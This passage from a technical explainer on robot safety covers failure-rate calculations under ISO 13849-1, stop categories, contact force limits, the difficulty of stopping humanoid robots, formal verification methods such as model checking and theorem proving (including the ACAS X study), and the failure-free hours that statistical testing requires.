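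Four things determine the PFHD. One is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel, meaning each complete path from sensor to brake. The MTTFD is a statistical average, not a guarantee for an individual part. A channel with an MTTFD of 100 years fails dangerously at a rate of 1/(100 × 8,760), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level c. For most architectures, designers may not claim more than 100 years per channel, however good the parts are, so an untested single channel cannot achieve better than level c.

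The second is the architecture, which the standard calls the category. Category B is a single channel of ordinary parts and can reach level b at most. Category 1 uses parts with a long record in similar applications, which generally excludes microprocessors, and can reach c. In category 2, the machine tests the channel regularly and can reach d, but a fault between tests can still disable the function. Categories 3 and 4 keep working after any single fault, usually because they have two channels, and both can reach e.

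Suppose the warehouse robot gets a second channel with its own scanner, controller and brake, again with an MTTFD of 100 years. If the two channels failed independently and hourly tests found every fault, the safety function would be lost only if both failed in the same hour, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹². Real systems are far more likely to fail, mostly because one cause can disable both channels and tests miss some faults.

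Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. With 60% coverage, the other 40% stay hidden and accumulate over the 20 years of use that the standard assumes. By a rough calculation, the rate of a second failure occurring after a hidden one is then about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 99% coverage, this rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables both channels, as when dust covers both scanner windows or a voltage surge destroys both controllers. If 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels, they add 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times as much as hidden faults add at 99% coverage. If the share is 10%, they add 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the robot drops to level d even with perfect tests.

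This share is hard to measure, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist. Designers score points for measures such as protecting against contamination and electromagnetic interference (25 points), using different technologies in the two channels (20) and separating the channels' wiring (15). They need 65 points out of 100. According to DGUV, the standard's simplified calculation treats 65 points as equivalent to a share of 2%. In a well-tested two-channel system, the largest contribution to the result can therefore depend on a checklist score.

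### A worked emergency stop

The Siemens feasibility study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reproduces a complete calculation for a conventional emergency stop. Pressing the button sends a signal to a fail-safe controller, which cuts power to the motors by opening two contactors (heavy-duty switches).

| Link | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
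| Detection: emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: controller and its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The links form a chain, so their dangerous failure rates add up. Under ISO 13849-1, the total is one dangerous failure in about 15,000 years. This is slightly better than the band for performance level e, but engineers still grade it e. The controller and its modules account for about two thirds of the total rate.

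The two standards give different reliability figures for the same hardware. The IEC 62061 figure is five times worse for the contactors and almost eight times better for the button. Both totals still support the highest grade normally used for machines, but the difference suggests that engineers should rely only on the order of magnitude. A wrong setting doesn't affect the result, so the robot with its scanner set to 1.0 m would have the same PFHD as one set to 2.4 m.

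### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three ways a machine can stop, called stop categories. These are unrelated to the architecture categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Possible use in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Emergency stop, with spring-loaded brakes that close when power fails |
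| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Stop while the arm carries a long rail that a sudden halt might throw |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power, while a monitor checks that it stays still | Short pause while someone walks past |

An emergency stop uses category 0 or 1. It is a back-up for when other safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them. It cannot replace the scanner, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button first.

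Stop categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off. This is convenient because a machine usually needs no computer or electricity to stay where it is. An arm holding a heavy part in the air is an exception, since it may sink when its motors lose power. Engineers usually solve this with a mechanical brake that closes when power is lost. Since 2015, ISO 13849-1 has also allowed designers to define separate safety functions for when power is available and when it has failed. The function for power failure may have a lower reliability target if the risk assessment supports it.

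### Working within reach of the robot

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the new ISO 10218, lists three capabilities for applications in which people and robots share a space. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a protective distance between the robot and people, which was 2.4 m for the aisle. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below set limits. In a monitored standstill, the robot stays powered while a safety function checks that it does not move. The standard now classes this as a general safety function rather than a separate collaborative mode.

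The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the earlier requirements were the same for every industrial robot, regardless of size or payload. Class I now covers very weak robots, whose control systems usually need only level b, and the standard includes a test for the maximum force such a robot can exert. Most industrial robots will be in class II, which has stricter requirements.

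ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits for contact on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The specification gives a maximum pressure for each point and a maximum force for each region of the body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 N when the robot presses someone against something and 280 N for a brief impact. For the face, it is 65 N, with no higher allowance for impacts.

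Designers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_H and m_R are the moving masses of the person and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 25,000 N/m and 40 kg. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg can therefore hit someone's chest at up to 280/√(8 × 25,000), or 0.63 m/s. If it is carrying a 10 kg part, the limit falls to 0.48 m/s. The calculation covers force only, so a sharp part could still exceed the pressure limit at that speed.

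Pain is a cautious criterion for setting contact limits, because most people feel pain well before they are injured. However, the volunteers whose pain thresholds were measured were healthy adults, and ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public. In a supermarket, a robot arm could meet every limit and still hurt a frail customer or a child whose face is level with the gripper.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

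A walking humanoid stays upright because a controller corrects its balance many times a second. If someone cuts the power in mid-step, it falls. Locking the joints wouldn't reliably prevent the fall, because a rigid robot on one foot can topple too. The safe state is therefore a balanced standstill, which the robot can only hold while its sensors, computer, software and motors all work.

The Siemens engineers call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a small work cell to find out where the established methods stop working. In it, a Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid sold for research, walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The cell measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closes off most of it, and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sends the robot a wireless stop message. Software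 on the robot's computer then commands the walking controller to halt. The robot may not move again until an operator resets the system.

Existing methods cover failures of the wireless link. Engineers assume that the network can lose, repeat, delay or corrupt any message, so the equipment at each end checks sequence numbers, timing and checksums. If valid messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot halts. According to DGUV, undetected transmission errors may account for at most 1% of the permitted failure rate.

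The methods cannot be applied beyond the point where the message arrives, because the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware and nobody has established a failure rate for the balance controller. At this place in the chain, the conventional emergency stop has two contactors, which contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to the PFHD. The humanoid has no equivalent figure, so its chain as a whole has no PFHD or performance level. The engineers also gave the robot a laser scanner that stops it near obstacles, but left the scanner out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence.

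*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* breaks the response time down as follows.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30 to 39 ms, with the watchdog set to 192 ms |
| Robot receives the message | 5 to 20 ms |
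| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3 to 1.0 s |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, assuming normal wireless delay. If a message arrived just before the watchdog expired, the total would be 1.27 seconds, which is arguably the better estimate of the worst case.

The team also interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This shows that the mechanism works, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve.

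The warehouse robot needs 0.95 seconds to stop, so the humanoid is not much slower, but engineers can't predict its stop as well. A wheeled robot stops sooner if it brakes harder, whereas a humanoid that stops too abruptly can lose its balance. The humanoid can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. It can also fall after a successful stop if the software crashes or someone bumps into it.

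The engineers do not claim level e or SIL 3 for the complete system, and they present the emergency-stop figures as an illustration of the method because they have not recalculated them for their own components. They tentatively compare the halt to stop category 1. Category 2 seems a closer fit, since the robot keeps its power after it stops, but it would also require reliable monitoring of the standstill. The engineers leave stopping distances at different speeds and the rate of false alarms for a follow-up study. No standard for industrial humanoids exists yet to settle such questions, although one is in preparation. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

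### How much room 1.1 seconds requires

ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as S = K·T + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time, and C is the same reach allowance as in the aisle formula. At 1.6 m/s and 1.1 seconds, K·T is 1.76 m. A curtain with 30 mm resolution adds 0.13 m, for a total of 1.89 m.

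If the curtain runs along one of the 3 m sides, the cell is only 1.5 m deep and no point in it is far enough from the curtain. The curtain would have to stand at least 0.39 m outside the cell, and even then the robot could work only along the far edge. If the curtain runs along a 1.5 m side, the robot has to stay in the furthest 1.1 m. With a stopping time of 1.27 seconds, the required distance grows to 2.16 m.

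These figures also assume that the robot doesn't approach the curtain. If it walks towards the person at 0.5 m/s, it covers another 0.55 m in 1.1 seconds. The study restricts the robot's speed and route, which limits this extra distance, but the Siemens engineers don't calculate a separation for their cell. A larger cell could solve the problem in a real installation, but floor space costs money, and humanoids are attractive partly because they are supposed to fit into workplaces built for people.

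Letting the robot fall at every emergency stop seems workable in a closed cell. A falling robot can only hit people within roughly its own height, and a curtain 2 m away would keep them out of range. The designers could then use contactors to cut power and claim level e for the chain. They would have to accept broken robots and make sure that nothing dangerous, such as a container of acid, fell with them. In a shared aisle, however, someone may be standing next to the robot when it loses power.

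### What a failure rate means for software

A failure rate makes sense for brakes because individual brakes fail at unpredictable times, but the average rate across a large batch is fairly stable. Software does not wear out, and an ordinary program with the same inputs and internal state gives the same output every time. If that output is wrong, engineers call the failure systematic. They can remove its cause only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions.

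A failure rate for software therefore depends on how often the situation that triggers the error occurs where the software is used. The program with the 1.0 m setting always works for a worker who stands still and always fails for one who walks towards the robot at full speed. Its failure rate would be low in a warehouse where people mostly stand at benches and high in one where they often walk towards the robot at full speed.

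Counting the errors in a program doesn't establish whether it is safe. DGUV cites estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software, two or three in well-written software, and fewer than one per 10,000 lines in the Space Shuttle's. Even at the Shuttle's rate, a controller with 20,000 lines could contain an error or two, and the count doesn't show whether they affect the brakes. Adding a second channel that runs the same program doesn't help, because it contains the same errors, just as a second scanner doesn't help if it has the same wrong setting.

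IEC 61508 requires a software development process that becomes stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, rather than assigning software a failure rate. The process includes written requirements, reviews, restrictions on programming languages, tests of each module and independent assessment. The standard's tables grade techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". From SIL 2 upwards, the 2010 edition advises against two techniques that matter for adaptive robots: using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and letting software reconfigure itself during operation.

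A strict development process is only indirect evidence of reliability. It is hard to show that software developed to SIL 3 fails less than once in 10 million hours, and the link between process and failure rate is largely a convention. This convention is reasonable for a protective stop, whose program may be short enough for an assessor to read in full. It is much less convincing for a learned controller, because reviewers can check the code that runs the network but not the trained weights that determine most of its behaviour.

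Engineers can still estimate how often a network fails in a particular place. Suppose the warehouse robot relied on a camera and a network to detect people, met ten people an hour, and missed one in a thousand for long enough to hit them. That is 10⁻² dangerous failures per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for level a. To reach level d, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in 10 million. A second copy of the same network would tend to miss the same people if it received similar images. A laser scanner fails for different reasons, so it is a much better second channel.

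Designers of a wheeled robot can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the network out of the safety function and relying on the scanner and brakes. Designers of a humanoid that works next to people can leave the network out of detection but not out of reaction, because the software that keeps the robot upright also has to stop it.

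## Proving properties of decisions and motion

An assessor can read all of the short program that controls a protective stop and still miss a sequence of events that makes it fail. Engineers use formal verification to find such sequences or rule them out. They describe the robot in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, state a property such as "the robot never drives while a person is near", and use software to check the property against every run the description allows.

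Tests cover only the runs that were performed. A formal proof can cover infinitely many runs, but of a mathematical model rather than the robot itself. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that tests and simulations can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, while a proof can rule out errors in a model but cannot show that the model is realistic. A formal proof therefore shows that a property holds if the robot and its surroundings behave as the model describes.

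### Searching every state

Model checking is an automatic search through all states of a model for a violation of a property. A very small model of the warehouse robot needs only two facts. The robot is driving, braking or standing, and a person is either near (within 2.4 m) or away. That makes six states, and five kinds of event lead from one to another:

- A job arrives, and a standing robot starts to drive.
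- A job ends, and a driving robot parks.
- A person comes near, and a driving robot starts to brake.
- A braking robot comes to a standstill.
- A person goes away.

The property is G ¬(driving ∧ near), which means that the robot is never driving while a person is near. It allows the robot to brake while a person is near, because the 2.4 m includes room to brake. The checker starts with the robot standing still and nobody near, then explores the states reachable from there, one event at a time.

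| Events so far | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Standing, away |
| 1 | Standing, near; driving, away |
| 2 | Braking, near; **driving, near** |

The search has found a violation after two events, and the checker prints the path that leads to it, called a counterexample. A worker walks up to the parked robot, a job arrives, and the robot drives off with her beside it. The designers had made the scanner trigger the brakes only when someone enters the zone, and she entered while the robot was already stationary. The robot would have passed the obvious test, in which somebody steps in front of it while it is moving.

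Suppose the designers change the first rule so that a job starts the robot only if nobody is near. The checker now reaches five states, none of which is "driving, near", and stops when it finds that no event leads to a new one. Every run, however long, passes only through these five states, so the property holds for every run.

The corrected robot fails a different property, that every waiting job eventually starts. The counterexample is a loop in which the worker stays near the robot forever. No change to the robot can remove this loop without breaking the safety property, so the designers have to assume that people eventually move away.

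### When there are too many states

Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and each extra position multiplies it by far more. Engineers call this growth state explosion. If the designers divide an aisle of 20 m by 3 m into 10 cm squares, the robot can be in any of 6,000 squares and so can a worker. With 16 possible speeds, that makes 576 million states. A checker that visits a million states a second would need about ten minutes to search them all. Adding a second worker would multiply the number of states by 6,000, and the search would take 40 days.

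One remedy is to leave out detail, as the six-state model did when it replaced every position with "near" or "away". This is safe only if "near" includes everyone the robot could hit. Many checkers also represent large sets of states with a single formula instead of visiting each state. These methods help a great deal, but people must still decide what the model can omit, and omitting the wrong detail can hide a fault.

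Some properties have no useful yes-or-no answer because parts fail at random. In probabilistic model checking, engineers attach a probability to each event, and the checker computes how likely a violation is. Suppose the scanner window is dusty on one shift in twenty. The scanner misses one person in 10,000 when the window is clean and one in 100 when it is dusty, and the robot meets 100 people per shift. The probability of at least one miss during a shift is then

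0.95 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.041

Dusty shifts account for more than three quarters of this, so cleaning the window would help more than buying a slightly better scanner. The calculation is exact for the model, but the answer is no more reliable than the four input figures, which all came from outside the model.

The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues covers uses of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on swarms of foraging robots. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic verification to an aircraft warning system, in tasks agreed with the system's development team.

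### Proofs about motion

Dividing the aisle into squares also distorts the physics, because a real robot moves continuously. Engineers call a machine that combines separate decisions with continuous motion a hybrid system. They can verify such systems by theorem proving, in which a person and a program construct a mathematical proof step by step. The proof can hold for every position and speed.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for these proofs, and KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for it. Without steering, the warehouse robot's program might look like this:

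( ( a := −b ∪ ( ?safe ; a := A ) ) ; move for at most ε seconds )*

The sign ∪ means "either of these". The robot is always allowed to brake, which sets its acceleration a to −b. It may accelerate at A only if the test "safe" succeeds. It then moves according to the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a, meaning that speed v is the rate of change of position x, and acceleration a is the rate of change of speed. The star means that the whole sequence repeats any number of times. The formula *start* → [program] d > 0 means that every run from a permitted starting state leaves a positive distance d to the obstacle. Angle brackets instead of square ones would mean that at least one run does.

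The difficult part is to find a test that makes the formula true. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot never hits a fixed obstacle if it accelerates only when

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

| Symbol | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| d | Distance to the nearest obstacle | To be calculated |
| v | Current speed | 1.5 m/s |
| b | Braking the robot can rely on | 2 m/s² |
| A | Greatest acceleration | 1 m/s² |
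| ε | Longest time until the next decision takes effect | 0.2 s |

For the warehouse robot, v²/2b is 0.56 m and the rest of the distance is 1.5 × (0.02 + 0.30), or 0.48 m. The robot may therefore keep accelerating only while the obstacle is more than about 1.04 m away.

The condition follows from the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for the whole 0.2 seconds. It covers εv + Aε²/2, or 0.32 m, in that time and reaches 1.7 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/2b, or 0.72 m, for a total of 1.04 m. Rearranging the sum gives the formula above. If the robot holds its speed instead, A is zero and the required distance falls to 0.86 m, the ordinary stopping distance.

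To cover runs of any length, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats. Here the invariant is d > v²/2b: the distance to the obstacle is greater than the braking distance, so the robot can still stop in time. It is true at the start, when the robot is stationary and clear of the obstacle. Braking preserves it because both distances shrink by the same amount. Accelerating preserves it because the test allows acceleration only when the invariant will still hold. Since v²/2b is never negative, the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero.

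Mitsch and colleagues proved this for robots driving along curves as well as straight lines. To simplify the arithmetic, they measured distance along the two axes of the map and used the larger value, so an obstacle lying exactly on a diagonal has to be 1.47 m away. The proof leaves v, b, A and ε as symbols, so it also covers a robot with different brakes. With worn brakes that slow the robot at 1 m/s², for example, the required distance becomes 1.77 m.

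For obstacles that move at up to V, they added the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s raises the warehouse robot's requirement to 2.72 m if the robot is accelerating. If the robot is holding its speed, the requirement is 2.38 m, the same figure the industrial separation formula gives before margins. This agreement is reassuring but expected, since both calculations add up the same worst-case movements.

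The theorem for moving obstacles guarantees only that the robot is stationary in any collision. The robot could satisfy it by stopping just past a blind corner, where someone in a hurry cannot avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger version, "passive friendly" safety, which leaves other road users enough room to stop. If the worker needs half a second to react and slows down at 2 m/s², this adds 1.44 m to the required separation.

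A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety theorems, so the team also proved that a safe robot can reach its goal. This required assumptions about how other agents behave. To prove that a robot can cross an intersection, for example, they assumed that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the way forever.

These proofs don't depend on how the robot selects its route, so they also cover a learned planner, as long as a separate check rejects any command that fails the test. But they require a correct distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes a problem if a learned component has to detect the obstacle.

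### Checking the choices of a program

A robot also has to decide which job to do first and where to wait, and stopping distances don't determine those decisions. Some developers program them as a rational agent, which is a program with explicit goals, stored facts (called beliefs) and rules for choosing what to do next. Because the rules are explicit, a model checker can run the program through every combination of facts that the sensors might report.

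Suppose the warehouse robot's agent has two rules. If the battery is low, it goes to the charger, and if the fire alarm sounds, it moves away from the exits. The charger is next to an exit. The property to prove is that the robot never chooses the charger while the alarm is sounding. The checker goes through the four combinations of battery and alarm and finds that the property fails when the battery is low during an alarm, because the battery rule comes first in the program. Swapping the rules fixes this.

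Real agents have many more facts and act over many steps, so the search is much larger. Luckcuck and colleagues list examples that use GWENDOLEN, a programming language for such agents, and AJPF, a model checker for them. Researchers have applied the two to a pilotless aircraft, a satellite and a rescue robot. AJPF checks the agent program itself, which leaves less room for a mismatch between the model and the code.

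The result covers the agent's choices but not its perception. If the microphone fails and the agent never stores the fact that the alarm is sounding, the robot may still go to the charger without violating the property that the checker tested. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the stored facts are correct.

Luckcuck recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions and learned components for jobs such as recognising objects, which are hard to express as rules. Many newer robots instead use a foundation model for high-level decisions, so there are no rules to check. Engineers could add a small governor agent that approves or refuses each action the model proposes, and verify that agent instead. This works for the charger, but not for hazards that are hard to list, such as the cleaning solvents.

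### Building the controller from the specification

In formal synthesis, engineers have a program derive a controller from the specification instead of writing one and then checking it. The program treats the task as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the surroundings do.

In the six-state model, the program first marks "driving, near" as forbidden. It then looks for states from which the surroundings could force the robot into the forbidden state. It finds none, because a driving robot brakes when a person comes near. Next, it removes every command that would lead into the forbidden state, in this case the command to start a job while a person is near. The designers made the same correction by hand after they saw the counterexample.

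Sometimes no controller can satisfy the specification. If it also required every job to start within a minute, the worker could make that impossible by standing next to the robot for two minutes. The program would report this, and the designers would have to relax the deadline or assume that people leave within a certain time. One widely used format, General Reactivity (1), requires designers to separate assumptions about the surroundings from guarantees about the robot. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues includes an example with search-and-rescue robots.

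Synthesis removes programming errors, but it reproduces any errors in the specification. The guarantees also no longer hold if an assumption fails. For example, if the designers assume that nobody stays for more than a minute, the proof doesn't cover what the robot does when someone stays longer.

### What researchers have used

The surveys suggest that model checking dominates research on robots. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) covers papers from 2007 to 2018. Those papers most often described a robot as a set of states and transitions (33 instances) and most often stated its properties in a logic (32). Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that model checking is popular because it is fairly easy to explain to people without training in formal methods, and that theorem provers are rarer because using them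 well takes expert knowledge.

In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) extended the review period to 2024 and selected 181 papers from 20,764 search results.

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification (checking the robot while it operates) | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
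| Specification only | 6 |
| Combination of methods | 31 |

The categories overlap, so the counts add up to more than 181. Seventeen percent of the papers combined methods, compared with 13% in the earlier survey. Theorem proving has become more common in recent years, possibly because state explosion limits what model checkers can do. Model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving may lead by less than the counts suggest, because Azaiez and colleagues searched for these three by name.

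Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot's learned or similar components. The number per year has been rising since 2018 but has never exceeded six. These papers used much the same methods as the rest, but relied more on controller synthesis. Proofs about neural networks are a separate subject, but these figures suggest that formal methods for robots have mostly been applied to parts that people programmed.

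The surveys count publications, many of which describe laboratory examples, so they don't show how often companies use formal methods or whether the robots became safer. Luckcuck and colleagues found resistance among robot developers, who tend to regard formal methods as a complicated extra step that delays the product without adding value.

### ACAS X

Aviation provides a better test, because researchers verified a system intended for commercial aircraft while its developers were still working on it. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses among 16 such advisories using a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised to make collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots unnecessarily.

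No engineer wrote the table's entries, so nobody can check it by reading the reasoning behind them. In this respect it resembles a learned component. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, verified it indirectly, in three steps:

1. They worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which the aircraft will stay apart if the pilot follows it. "Apart" means at least 500 ft horizontally or 100 ft vertically.
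2. They proved in KeYmaera that the safe regions are correct, given how quickly the pilot reacts and how strongly the aircraft accelerates.
3. They compared the regions with the table's advisory at each of 648,591,384,375 points.

Assuming the pilot reacts after 3 seconds, the table's advisory was provably safe, or no advisory would have been, at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a provably safe advisory was available but the table didn't give it.

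In one of these cases, the two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. One is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the other, 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 ft apart horizontally. The table issues the climbing pilot an advisory not to climb. She levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft descends onto hers. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, so the ACAS X team began improving that estimate.

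The 2.3% is not the probability of an accident, because the points are denser where encounters are more dangerous and aircraft don't reach them all equally often. The model also did not consider later advisories, with which ACAS X would correct itself in many of those cases. The 97.7% is limited too, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. They checked only the points stored in the table, although the system calculates values between them in flight, and they left out the corrections it makes for the ground and for other equipped aircraft.

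*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later removed one of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre. It proved that a pilot who starts in a safe region always has a way to avoid the collision. The proof still limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

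Engineers also need proofs that still apply after the system changes. The safe regions are written with symbols instead of fixed numbers, so engineers can check a new version of the table against the same regions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X as an example of transferring a proof from one version of a model to another. This is an easy case because the two versions describe the same safe region with different formulas, and a robot whose behaviour changes would need more than this kind of transfer.

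### "It is proved, therefore it is safe"

This inference holds only if the model matches the robot, the property is the right one, the code matches the model, and the proof tool is sound.

The model is often the weakest point. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes have worn down to 1 m/s² but its software assumes 2 m/s². The test allows it to accelerate towards a rack 1.05 m away, and it hits the rack at about 1.2 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this robot. Engineers can reduce the danger by modelling the weakest braking they expect over the robot's life, which makes the robot slower, and by measuring the brakes regularly. Mitsch and colleagues also derived monitors from their models. These compare the robot's actual movement with the predicted movement and stop the robot if the two differ, though a robot with faulty brakes may stop too late.

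An exact property can still be the wrong one to prove. A robot can satisfy "no collision while moving" and still block a fire exit, drop a metal rail on someone's foot or stop in front of a forklift. More proofs don't solve this, because someone has to think of each property first. Hazard analysis helps to find missing properties, and so does showing the counterexamples to people who work in the aisle, who may well recognise a situation that the designers considered impossible.

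The code can differ from a correct model. Luckcuck and colleagues call the step from model to program the "last link" and note that it often lacks a formal justification. The program might implement the 1.04 m test correctly but receive its scans 0.3 seconds late. The true value of ε is then 0.5 seconds, and the robot needs 1.88 m. One remedy is to generate the code from the verified model, and another is to prove that the code implements it. Mitsch and colleagues cite separate work that used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify a C program for the same kind of obstacle avoidance. That work covered the robot's motion only with a pen-and-paper argument, so the two proofs complement each other.

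The risk that an unsound tool accepts a false proof is probably the least of the four worries. KeYmaera X checks every proof step with a small core of code, so an error elsewhere in the tool can prevent a proof from succeeding but can't make a false one pass. For the same reason, it matters little whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. If language models reduce the work of writing proofs, engineers could verify far more robot software, but a machine-written proof about the wrong property or an unrealistic model is no better than a human-written one with the same flaw. Model checkers are often larger programs without such a core, so important results are worth checking with a second tool.

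The proof shows only that the robot won't hit a fixed obstacle provided that its brakes achieve 2 m/s², each decision takes effect within 0.2 seconds and the scanner reports the nearest obstacle correctly. It does not by itself establish that the robot is safe. Engineers can measure each of these conditions, so they can use the proof to decide what to test.

This is a strong reason to combine proof with simulation and physical trials. A simulation can expose a missing property, and a trial can show that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. The ACAS X researchers turned their counterexamples into simulation tests, which directed testing towards situations that random encounters might rarely produce. Even a crude simulation can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field tests.

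## Testing, simulation and statistical evidence

A brake test can show that the warehouse robot slowed at 2 m/s² on one floor, on one day, with one load. A failure means something is wrong, but after a pass engineers still have to use the cases they tested to argue that the robot is safe in the far larger number they didn't. They can sample ordinary operation to estimate how often the robot fails, but this takes a very long time. They can also choose difficult situations on purpose, which uncovers faults quickly but doesn't by itself give a failure rate.

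### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the robot has a probability p of failing dangerously in any hour. It gets through one hour with probability 1 − p, and through n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The engineers want a test so long that a robot with failure rate p, or a worse one, would rarely pass it. If C is the confidence they want, they set e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

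n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than p per hour, a robot must run for about 3/p hours without a failure, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for performance level d, therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours.

| Rate to show at 95% confidence | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
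|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340 years |

The result means that a robot that misses the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the robot meets the target.

A robot that exceeds the reliability target can also fail the test. One that is twice as reliable as required has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, and one that is ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the required test time rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

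Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles.

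This is a lower limit, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. That takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show it. Injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so the basic comparison would need only about 4 million injury-free miles.

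### The case against very low failure rates

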